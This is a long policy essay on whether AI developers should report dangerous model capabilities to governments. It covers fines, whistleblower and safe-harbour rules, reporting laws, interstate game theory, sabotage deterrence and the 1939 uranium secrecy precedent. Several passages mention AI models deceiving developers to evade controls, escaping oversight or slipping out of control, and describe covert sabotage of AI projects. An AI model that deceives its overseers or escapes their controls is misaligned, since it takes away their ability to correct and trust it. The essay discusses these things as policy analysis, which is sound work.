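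| Law | Maximum fine for this developer | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | $1 million | 18 minutes |
| **New York, repeat violation** | $3 million | 53 minutes |
| **European Union** | $900 million | 11 days |

With a fine of $1 million, the developer would save money by staying silent even if it were certain to be caught. If it failed to send New York four quarterly summaries, and each failure counted as a violation, the fines would total at most $10 million. With a fine of $900 million, it should report if the chance of detection is above 14 percent. This assumes that regulators would impose the maximum and that the law requires the report.

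Small fines can still work when reporting is cheap. A developer that would spend $100,000 on a routine summary has no reason to risk $1 million by not filing it. Discovery can also cause losses beyond the fine. If it would cost the developer another $500 million in lost customers and lawsuits, the developer should report in California once the chance of discovery passes 25 percent.

Employees can raise that chance. If 20 people know about a capability and each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling the authorities, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If each has a 2 percent chance, the figure is 33 percent. Employees face their own volunteer's dilemma, since each may wait for a colleague to take the risk.

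SB 53 lowers that risk for employees whose job is to assess or manage the danger of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and send them monthly updates on the resulting investigation.

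### Safe harbours

A government can reduce the disadvantages of reporting instead of punishing silence more heavily. One way to do this is a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects people from some penalties if they meet set conditions.

Pilots, for example, have been able to report safety problems to NASA, the US space agency, since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, normally waives the fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots who have committed another violation in the past five years. Pilots report to an agency that has no power to punish them, and they can check the conditions for protection before deciding whether to report.

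Copying this for AI would be harder. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* predicts that most early reports will come from five to ten companies, so removing a company's name from a report about the best hacking model in the world wouldn't do much to hide who sent it. A developer could also lose customers by reporting a dangerous capability, unlike a pilot who admits misreading an altimeter, so immunity from fines would protect it from only a small part of what it stands to lose.

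The proposal therefore includes wider protection, covering regulatory liability, trade secrets and reputational damage. Its suggested model is a 2015 US law on sharing information about cyber threats, which protects organisations from liability when they follow its rules for sharing. Developers may also need protection for the tests themselves. A tester whose model works out a nuclear secret could face prosecution for receiving it, and the only way to confirm that a model can design an illegal drug may be to make the drug.

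A safe harbour should protect the report without excusing what the company does next. If it also covered a developer that reported a danger and then released the model without safeguards, companies would treat reporting as permission to release. The rule also needs clear boundaries, because companies unsure what it covers may report everything, which makes the important reports harder to find, or keep quiet in case the protection doesn't apply. Experts interviewed for the proposal commonly complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague.

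### How coordinated disclosure would work

The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and adapts the system that security researchers use for software flaws. It has five stages:

1. A finder discovers the capability. This may be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports to a coordinator, preferably a single government office, giving it only the information it needs to decide who should act.
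3. The coordinator ranks the report by urgency and sends it to the agency responsible for that kind of danger. For hacking, this would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA.
4. The agency checks the claim and, if it is serious enough, alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile the developer tightens security around the model.
5. Agencies and the developer use the model to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure.

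In the imagined case, a hostile state builds a similar model a year later and achieves very little with it. That result depends on the agencies having a year to prepare and on nobody leaking the report. If a careless rival were three months behind, the agencies would have to check the claim, agree on a plan and begin repairs within weeks.

By the proposal's estimate, the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is small compared with the amount a developer could lose from a single delayed release. The choice of agency to host the coordinator matters more than its budget. The US AI Safety Institute, one of the candidates, belonged to a standards body with no power to regulate, so companies might have feared it less. CISA already works with the companies that run critical infrastructure and could probably act faster.

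Choosing a coordinator that can't punish developers solves only part of the commitment problem, because the coordinator passes reports to agencies that may be able to punish them. The proposal also recommends working groups that include private companies, counts AI companies among the intended defenders, and mentions sending reports to a whole group at once. Unless the coordinator restricted who could read each report, the system could reveal a developer's discovery to its rivals. On the other hand, sharing through a government office would help companies that want to share results but fear that doing so directly would break competition law.

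### What developers must report in December 2026

The United States once had a federal rule close to what the developer in the running example would need. A 2023 executive order required companies to give the government certain test results for models that might have dangerous capabilities. The order was legally vulnerable because it relied on a defence-production law that the government had used mainly for limited surveys of industry. The government has since rescinded the order (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

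State laws have filled some of the gap. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois deadlines below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and it has had the power to fine their developers since August 2026.

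| | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, in force** | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| **New York, from 2027** | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| **Illinois, from 2027** | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
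| **EU, in force** | Serious incident | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

All three states cut the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" an incident, which leaves more room for a slow investigation.

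These laws mostly concern things that have already gone wrong. The states use almost the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four events:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

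A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. A successful laboratory test of the hacking model isn't any of the four events, so the developer has no duty to report it within 15 days or 72 hours. This fits poorly with SB 53's findings, in which the legislature hoped that incident reports would help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended incident reporting for a somewhat different purpose, to learn what harm AI does after release.

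Officials may learn of the capability more slowly, through quarterly summaries. All three laws require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so unreleased models are partly covered. A developer that discovered the capability at a random point in the quarter would report it six or seven weeks later on average. The longest delay would be about 13 weeks, more than the 12-week head start in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In California, the developer can set a different schedule if it is reasonable, but New York's office has to agree to any change.

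The summary might not mention the capability. It covers danger from the company's own use of the model, such as the model escaping oversight. On a narrow reading, it does not cover the danger that criminals might steal the model or buy access to it later. The developer must also publish a summary of its wider risk assessments, but it can wait until the day it releases the model, by which time there may be no lead time left.

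SB 53 eases some of the problems of trust. It exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, and limits access to the summaries to staff who need them. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers can submit both confidentially. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, which gives governments somewhat more reason to believe a warning.

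But confidentiality doesn't give developers immunity. The attorney general can sue them for violations and may pass incident reports to the federal government. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. It is therefore a weak safeguard against a secret arrangement between a developer and the federal government.

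Europe's rules have a similar gap. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if its model reaches a threshold of training computation, or as soon as it knows that the model will. This notice can come before release, but it covers the size of the training run, not what the model can do. The AI Act largely leaves out models used only inside a company, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, adds deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the type. It also requires a report on a model's risks before the model goes on the market.

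Illinois will add outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that a developer must publish a summary of the auditor's report within 30 days and send the state a redacted copy. Under the engrossed version of the bill, audits would be annual and start in 2028. An annual audit may reveal that a company has ignored its own safety rules, but it will seldom come in time to give early warning of a dangerous capability.

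### Reporting the capability itself

Clymer and colleagues would close this gap by having developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally. They think the value of a warning depends on how much lead time it gives. They wrote in 2025 that the US and UK testing institutes had no mechanism for tracking internal models. The group included researchers at Chinese universities and Western organisations, so the idea of reporting to one's own government has support in both China and the West.

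Their proposal makes the commitment problem harder, though. They say governments may need new powers to intervene quickly when a danger is clear. Those powers would make a company's warning more useful to the public, but the company would have more reason to fear giving it.

As a partial answer, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggest in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a government could decide in advance which findings would trigger an emergency response and what the response would be. A developer could then work out the consequences of a report before making it. They also recommend regular interviews with employees, a hotline staffed by experts, and auditors based inside AI companies. These measures make detection more likely, so they work even on a developer that would rather say nothing.

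### Rules for everyone and promises from the willing

The benefit of a reporting rule depends on how many developers must follow it. Suppose two developers each gain 3 when either one reports. A developer that reports alone loses 4, including 2.5 from falling behind its rival. If both report, neither falls behind, so each loses only 1.5.

| | Rival reports | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer reports** | 1.5, 1.5 | −1, 3 |
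| **Developer stays silent** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both stay silent. An expected penalty of more than 1.5 for silence would make reporting the better choice whatever the rival did. Both would then report, neither would incur the penalty, and each would get 1.5 instead of 0. Developers can therefore gain from a law that threatens to punish them for silence. If the penalty applied to only one developer, that developer would report alone and get −1, so no company would volunteer to be the only one subject to it.

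The state laws and the EU's Act come closest to changing the incentives for every developer. But a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents in California and New York without facing the fines those laws set for large developers. A well-funded newcomer with a powerful model and few customers could be in that position.

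Testing agreements bind only companies that accept them. Several developers promised at the UK's 2023 AI summit to let its institute test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements with the US institute in 2024. The White House's testing framework and its September 2026 Accord on safety controls and audits are also voluntary. Europe's code of practice is optional too, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, although the AI Act still applies to Meta's models in Europe.

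Voluntary arrangements can help a developer that already wants to warn by giving it somewhere to send the report and someone to check it. They can also reassure companies that would report if they expected others to. But they don't remove the gain from staying silent while a rival reports. For a capability found in a test, as opposed to an incident, the mandatory laws mostly don't remove it either. A federal law could cover every American developer, but a company abroad that doesn't operate in the United States could still keep its discoveries secret.

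## Fear of a rival state

Even if every domestic developer reports what it finds, the home government still has to guess what foreign developers have, and foreign governments have to guess what the home government has just learned. Wrong guesses by states can lead to sabotage or war, while wrong guesses by companies may lead to lost revenue or skipped safety work.

Foreign governments may treat a company's AI model as a national weapon even if the company has little to do with its own government. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on how Chinese military writers discussed AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that played the board game Go better than any human. The writers regarded private firms' capabilities as an extension of American state power. If the Chinese government learns that an American company's model can break into defended networks, it will probably assume that the US government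 can use the model.

### Why states fail to reach a bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why states sometimes fail to reach one. They have private information about their strength and an incentive to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

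Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 in the fighting whoever won, so each expects 40 from war. Both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. Now suppose one state secretly acquires an AI model that can disable the other's air defences, which raises its chance of winning to 80 percent. It expects 70 from war and won't accept less, but its rival still thinks the odds are even and will concede no more than 60. The stronger state can't convince its rival by describing its advantage, because a bluffer would make the same claim, and a demonstration might let the rival fix its air defences.

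Sharing information wouldn't prevent every war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points, and a war would take 10 points from each. Their odds of winning are even today, but both know that AI will give one of them a 90 percent chance next year. Whatever they agree now, that state could then demand at least 80 points. The other state can expect 40 if it fights today and at most 20 if it waits. Learning more about the AI model would only make the weaker state surer that waiting would leave it worse off.

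### Concealing or revealing a capability

A state may hide a capability to surprise an enemy in wartime or to avoid spurring a rival to build the same thing. It may reveal the capability to deter an attack or get better terms in a negotiation. Brendan Green and Austin Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that the choice depends on whether the rival could counter the capability once it knew about it. If it could, the state may lose the capability by revealing it. Otherwise, the state gives up political influence for little benefit by keeping the capability secret.

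Suppose a secret capability is worth 10 to a state as a wartime reserve. Revealing it adds 20 in bargaining power, but if the rival then finds a countermeasure, the state loses all 30. The state should reveal the capability if the chance of a countermeasure is below two thirds.

A state that plans to exploit a software flaw should keep it secret, because a rival that learns of the flaw can easily patch it. Patching works less well against an AI model that finds new flaws every week. A state could prove that it had such a model by disclosing a few flaws and keeping the rest secret. But the proof could also prompt the rival to build a similar model.

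How recklessly a rival state would race depends on how far behind it is and how hostile it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind cuts corners on safety if it is very hostile to the leader and capable enough to have a chance of winning. It waits if it is only moderately hostile, or too weak to win even by cutting corners. Catching up can make a hostile state safer, because it no longer has to take such risks to win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the danger is greatest when teams are nearly level and know each other's capabilities.

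### When a state acts first

A state that fears a rival's AI project may attack or sabotage it before it is finished. Let p be the probability, in the state's view, that the rival is close to a decisive capability, L the state's loss if the rival obtains that capability, and C the state's expected loss from acting, including from retaliation. If the action is certain to work, the state should act when p × L is greater than C. With L at 100 and C at 30, it acts when p is above 30 percent.

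Suppose the state starts with p at 25 percent, so it holds back. Then the rival's laboratories stop publishing and its best researchers stop attending conferences. A country close to a decisive capability would do this 90 percent of the time, and one that wasn't close would do it 40 percent of the time, perhaps for commercial reasons.

| What the rival does | State's belief (p) | State's response |
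|---|---|---|
| **Keeps publishing** | 5% | Holds back |
| **Goes quiet** | 43% | Acts |
| **Proves that it has the capability** | 100% | Acts |

If the rival had always been secretive, the state's belief would stay at 25 percent, and even a rival with the capability would be safe. But sudden secrecy can provoke an attack even on a country that has nothing to hide. Iraq had no stockpile of banned weapons in 2003, but after years of obstructing inspectors it couldn't convince the United States of that. Washington had other reasons to invade, so the case is imperfect evidence.

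A confidential report could cause this kind of sudden silence. A government that takes the report seriously may classify the research, post guards at data centres and recruit the company's scientists. A foreign intelligence service might notice those changes without seeing the report.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

A leading state could try to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use its advantage to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine how the United States might do this. They worry that an adversary might start a war because it believes AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. They don't claim that AI will give any country such an advantage.

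In the basic game, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side would lose 30 in a war, and the rival would lose 100 if the leader exploited it. An aggressive leader would gain 60 from exploiting the rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. If the rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the leader is aggressive, it expects to lose 40 by keeping the peace, more than the 30 it would lose in a war, so it attacks.

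The leader might give up 20 to make a gesture of goodwill. A restrained leader would do this to avoid a war in which it would lose 30, but so would an aggressive one, which would still gain 60 − 20 = 40 by exploiting its advantage later. Because both types would make the gesture, the rival learns nothing from it and attacks anyway. Costly signals help a government identify honest developers, but they fail here because the aggressive type has the most to gain from being trusted.

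A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise can work, but in this example it has to be at least 60. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power over a state that dominated them all. The leader's intentions may also change when it gains power or when a new president takes office.

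A rival that is unsure of the leader's intentions has less reason to attack if it also doubts that a decisive advantage is possible. If it thinks the chance is only even, its expected loss from keeping the peace falls from 40 to 20, and it no longer attacks. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that would seize them if the United States broke its word.

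Some of these measures themselves reveal information. An adversary could infer from new rules for weapons designed with AI that such weapons are coming. The United States would also find it hard to prove that it had no secret AI models. Proving this might require letting outsiders track computing power across the country.

### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

The leader could also offer its rival something now. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

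Paying a laggard to stay out of the race might not work. Suppose winning is worth 100, and the laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning and would spend 4 on racing. It then expects to gain 16 by racing. The leader offers it 5 a year to stay out. After three years, the leader is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat, so the payments stop. The laggard can foresee that it will get only 15, so it races. A large payment at the start wouldn't help, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

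Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the pact. It also saves the two countries from duplicating research and lets the laggard avoid mistakes the leader has already made. Stafford and Trager find that the pact can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

When the rewards for winning are high, the two countries can reach a deal only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A country that is far behind can't force the leader to make a deal, and one that is nearly level probably has too good a chance of winning to give up the race.

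The model for the pact is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge that military alliances also contributed to this. Some critics think sharing civilian nuclear technology spread weapons technology. That objection is stronger for AI, because it is harder to tell medical AI research from research that could help someone make a biological weapon than to tell a power station from a bomb.

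### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project, so it has a reason not to try.

Rivals would begin by spying on the project. They might then sabotage it covertly, by getting insiders to tamper with a model or hackers to degrade its training. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling systems or the power plants that supply it, and as a last resort threaten wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM is already the default because protecting a project against all this would push its total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars and divert money from AI chips.

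The earlier example can show how such a system might fail. Suppose the state loses 5 by using covert sabotage, which works 40 percent of the time, and 30 by striking openly, which works 90 percent of the time. It has time for only one of them. As before, it loses 100 if the rival succeeds.

| State's belief that the rival is close | If sabotage is possible | If sabotage is impossible |
|---|---|---|
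| **Below 12.5%** | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| **12.5 to 33%** | Sabotages | Does nothing |
| **33 to 50%** | Sabotages | Strikes |
| **Above 50%** | Strikes | Strikes |

Better security protects the rival when suspicion is low, but when suspicion is between 33 and 50 percent, it leads the other state to strike openly instead of using sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising because it slows both sides down, but they warn that it could lead to this kind of military escalation. They think deterrence would be dangerously unstable if AI-driven surveillance made covert sabotage infeasible, because it would then depend on threats of missile attack.

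States sabotage each other's weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes among its examples. North Korea has nuclear weapons anyway, so sabotage may only delay a programme. The paper also mentions the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. A similar treaty for AI might limit how heavily countries could fortify their data centres, but that would also leave the centres vulnerable to criminals.

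Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Hendrycks and colleagues are at the high end and a 2025 study by Burdette and colleagues is at the low end. Patell and Guest also object that Hendrycks, in later work with Khoja, assumes that rivals can't trust each other and doesn't consider whether a state could earn that trust.

Secrecy makes deterrence less reliable, whichever estimate is right. A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about, and it may sabotage a harmless one because it can't see what the project is doing.

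### Secrecy in simulated races

No two states have yet raced to a decisive AI capability, but people have simulated such races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. The players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. An independent specialist then questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen over almost 200 hours of play.

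Theft of AI models or the methods behind them was one of the most common events. Companies usually emphasised safety when they spoke to governments, but often gave it low priority internally. Governments tended to react late. Players found it hard to cooperate, and often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety.

In the games, companies usually sided with their own governments, and the races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The facilitators became much more worried about direct military conflict after running the games. They also came to think that any successful agreement would have to guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments, which is close to the reassurance that Patell and Guest propose.

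These exercises are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it would. The findings are the facilitators' impressions, not counts of what happened in each game. The game may produce more disasters than reality would, because it starts with conditions that resemble a race and is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players also lose nothing by starting an imaginary war.

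### The US-China channel

The United States and China have begun to build a way to warn each other. After President Trump's state visit in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. One of China's motives, according to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, is the worry that American companies will develop powerful hacking tools and restrict Chinese access to them, leaving China's telecoms networks and infrastructure exposed. A programme that gives selected Western companies a head start in fixing their software could add to that worry.

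On September 25, after Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

A channel for reporting AI accidents to a rival state could stop an accident from looking like an attack. Suppose an American AI agent disables a Chinese hospital's network, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If Washington would report 80 percent of accidents and falsely claim an accident after 20 percent of attacks, a report should lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 20 percent. Silence should raise it to 80 percent, so once the channel exists, failing to use it becomes a reason for alarm.

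Washington can't tell Beijing about an AI accident it doesn't know about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to report to each other. California gives companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, which would be far too long if Beijing were deciding whether to retaliate.

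The two countries have made limited progress since September. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also planned to share methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, days after the US tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

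The next day, Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. This is the most specific commitment so far, but nobody has explained how either side would check that the other is keeping it. Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that, as of November 21, there were no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

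Like the American state laws, the channel as announced doesn't cover dangerous capabilities that a company has found in a test. A government that planned to use such a capability, or feared that the other government would copy it, would have good reason to leave such capabilities out.

### A report that starts a race

A developer that warns its government wants officials to prepare defences, but they may instead conclude that their country must build the capability first, as happened when physicists warned Washington about a possible German atomic bomb. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's argument that American labs have to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An official who thinks this way could treat a warning as a reason to speed up. If Beijing noticed, it might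 speed up too, and the warning would have helped start the race the developer feared.

Suppose the lead time from a report is worth 10 and a race between the two states is worth -40. The developer should report if doing so raises the chance of a race by less than 25 percentage points. For example, if the chance of a race is 10 percent without the report, the developer should report when doing so would raise it to 30 percent, but not when it would raise it to 40 percent.

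The developer can influence these figures by choosing what to report and to whom. It can leave out the method and send the report to the agency that defends networks, not the one that attacks them. If the report includes flaws in software that both countries use, the fixes will protect Chinese hospitals as well as American ones, provided officials release them. Evidence that the model is hard to control may also make officials less eager to have one of their own.

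Staying silent has a similar risk, because a rival state may be able to steal the model from the developer. The Chinese government could then learn about the capability and start racing while the US government was unaware of it and had prepared no defences.

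## The uranium precedent, 1939 to 1945

The closest historical precedent for the AI developer's choice is the one physicists in five countries faced between 1939 and 1942, when they had to decide whom to tell that a uranium bomb might be possible. Some tried to limit the news to a few people, others published it, and several warned their own governments, usually because they feared that a hostile government already knew.

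In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus struck by a neutron splits in two. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, which might run a power station or set off a bomb. At the start of 1939, nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons to do this.

### Szilard's pact and Joliot's refusal

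Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. According to the historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again in New York, where Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction and to Szilard meant taking precautions against it.

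On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris he suspected of working on the same problem. He mentioned bombs that would be dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", but he asked for no promise and said only that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission too, without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's team published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

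The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them back. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion.

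Joliot's team answered that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work. Szilard replied that the report concerned a different and harmless effect. Joliot cabled back that he favored publishing at once.

He had several reasons. He disliked secrecy on principle, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. He also doubted that everybody would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. In a letter of April 19 he accepted an agreement in principle but said it would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question.

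An example with invented numbers shows why that condition matters. Suppose Joliot valued complete secrecy at 8 and publishing first at 3, and would lose 3 in credit and funding if he kept quiet while somebody else published. He should then keep quiet only if he was at least 55 percent sure that everyone else would. If seven other laboratories were each independently 90 percent likely to stay silent, the chance that all seven would is 48 percent, so he should publish. Because one publication ends the secret, a pact of silence gets weaker with every laboratory that has to join.

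Joliot also overestimated his competition. The French believed physicists everywhere were working on the problem, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. With only one rival, and a 90 percent chance that it would keep quiet, the same payoffs would have favored silence.

On April 22 *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart concludes that this paper prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Those programmes might have started later anyway, because fission was already public knowledge and newspapers had begun to write about atomic explosions. But even a short delay might have been useful, since French, German and British physicists all stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September.

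### Three warnings to governments

Two of the first warnings went to the German government. In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a chemist at the University of Hamburg, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the army's weapons office. They knew only what had been published in journals. Weapons and Warfare quotes them as arguing that the first country to use the new explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage", but they didn't claim that a rival had a bomb project. The physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry at about the same time. Being first to warn brought a benefit, whereas in a volunteer's dilemma each of them would have waited for the other. Harteck explained after the war that scientific research had lacked support at the time.

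Szilard feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he then drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt, for Albert Einstein to sign. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* explains that Roosevelt knew of Einstein but had never heard of Szilard. The French had doubted a proposal from little-known refugees, so a famous signature was a sensible way to make the warning more believable.

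His fear was justified. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg's recollection that the German army had assigned scientists to the problem by September 1939, a month before Roosevelt received the letter. Roosevelt took the warning seriously enough to set up a committee, but it did very little. When Szilard asked the committee to organise secrecy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

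The third warning contained a discovery that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, made in March 1940. They worked out that a bomb could use a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, instead of tons of natural uranium. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* put the minimum at about a pound. According to a later note to the text, this was about 30 times too small, but even the corrected amount would fit in an aircraft.

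When Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote their 1940 memorandum on a uranium bomb, they had no evidence that Germany was building one. They thought it conceivable that it was, but also quite possible that nobody there had yet had the idea. They urged the British government to keep the report secret, because even a rumour connecting bombs with uranium separation might set a German scientist thinking. Such a rumour would have revealed a large part of the method, whereas news that an AI capability exists reveals little of the method in most cases.

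Frisch and Peierls also argued that Britain should start production at once. No shelter would protect many people, so the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a British one, and it would be too late to begin once Germany had the weapon. This argument works even if a German bomb is unlikely. Suppose Britain loses 5 units by building a bomb and 100 by facing a German bomb without one, and that having its own would avert 80 of the 100. Building is then worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb is above about 6 percent. A German official using the same figures would also choose to build, even if both countries would have preferred that neither did.

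In their 1940 memorandum to the British government, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls explained how a uranium bomb could be built, but doubted that Britain could use one because it would kill so many civilians. Once the government had the memorandum, they had no say in whether Britain would use the bomb. The MAUD Committee, a group of physicists, confirmed in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Churchill decided to go ahead with the project.

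In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a spy in London sent the committee's report to Moscow in October 1941. Roosevelt's science adviser briefed him on the report that same month. The Soviets did nothing with it at first. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, thought that information this good might be a trap.

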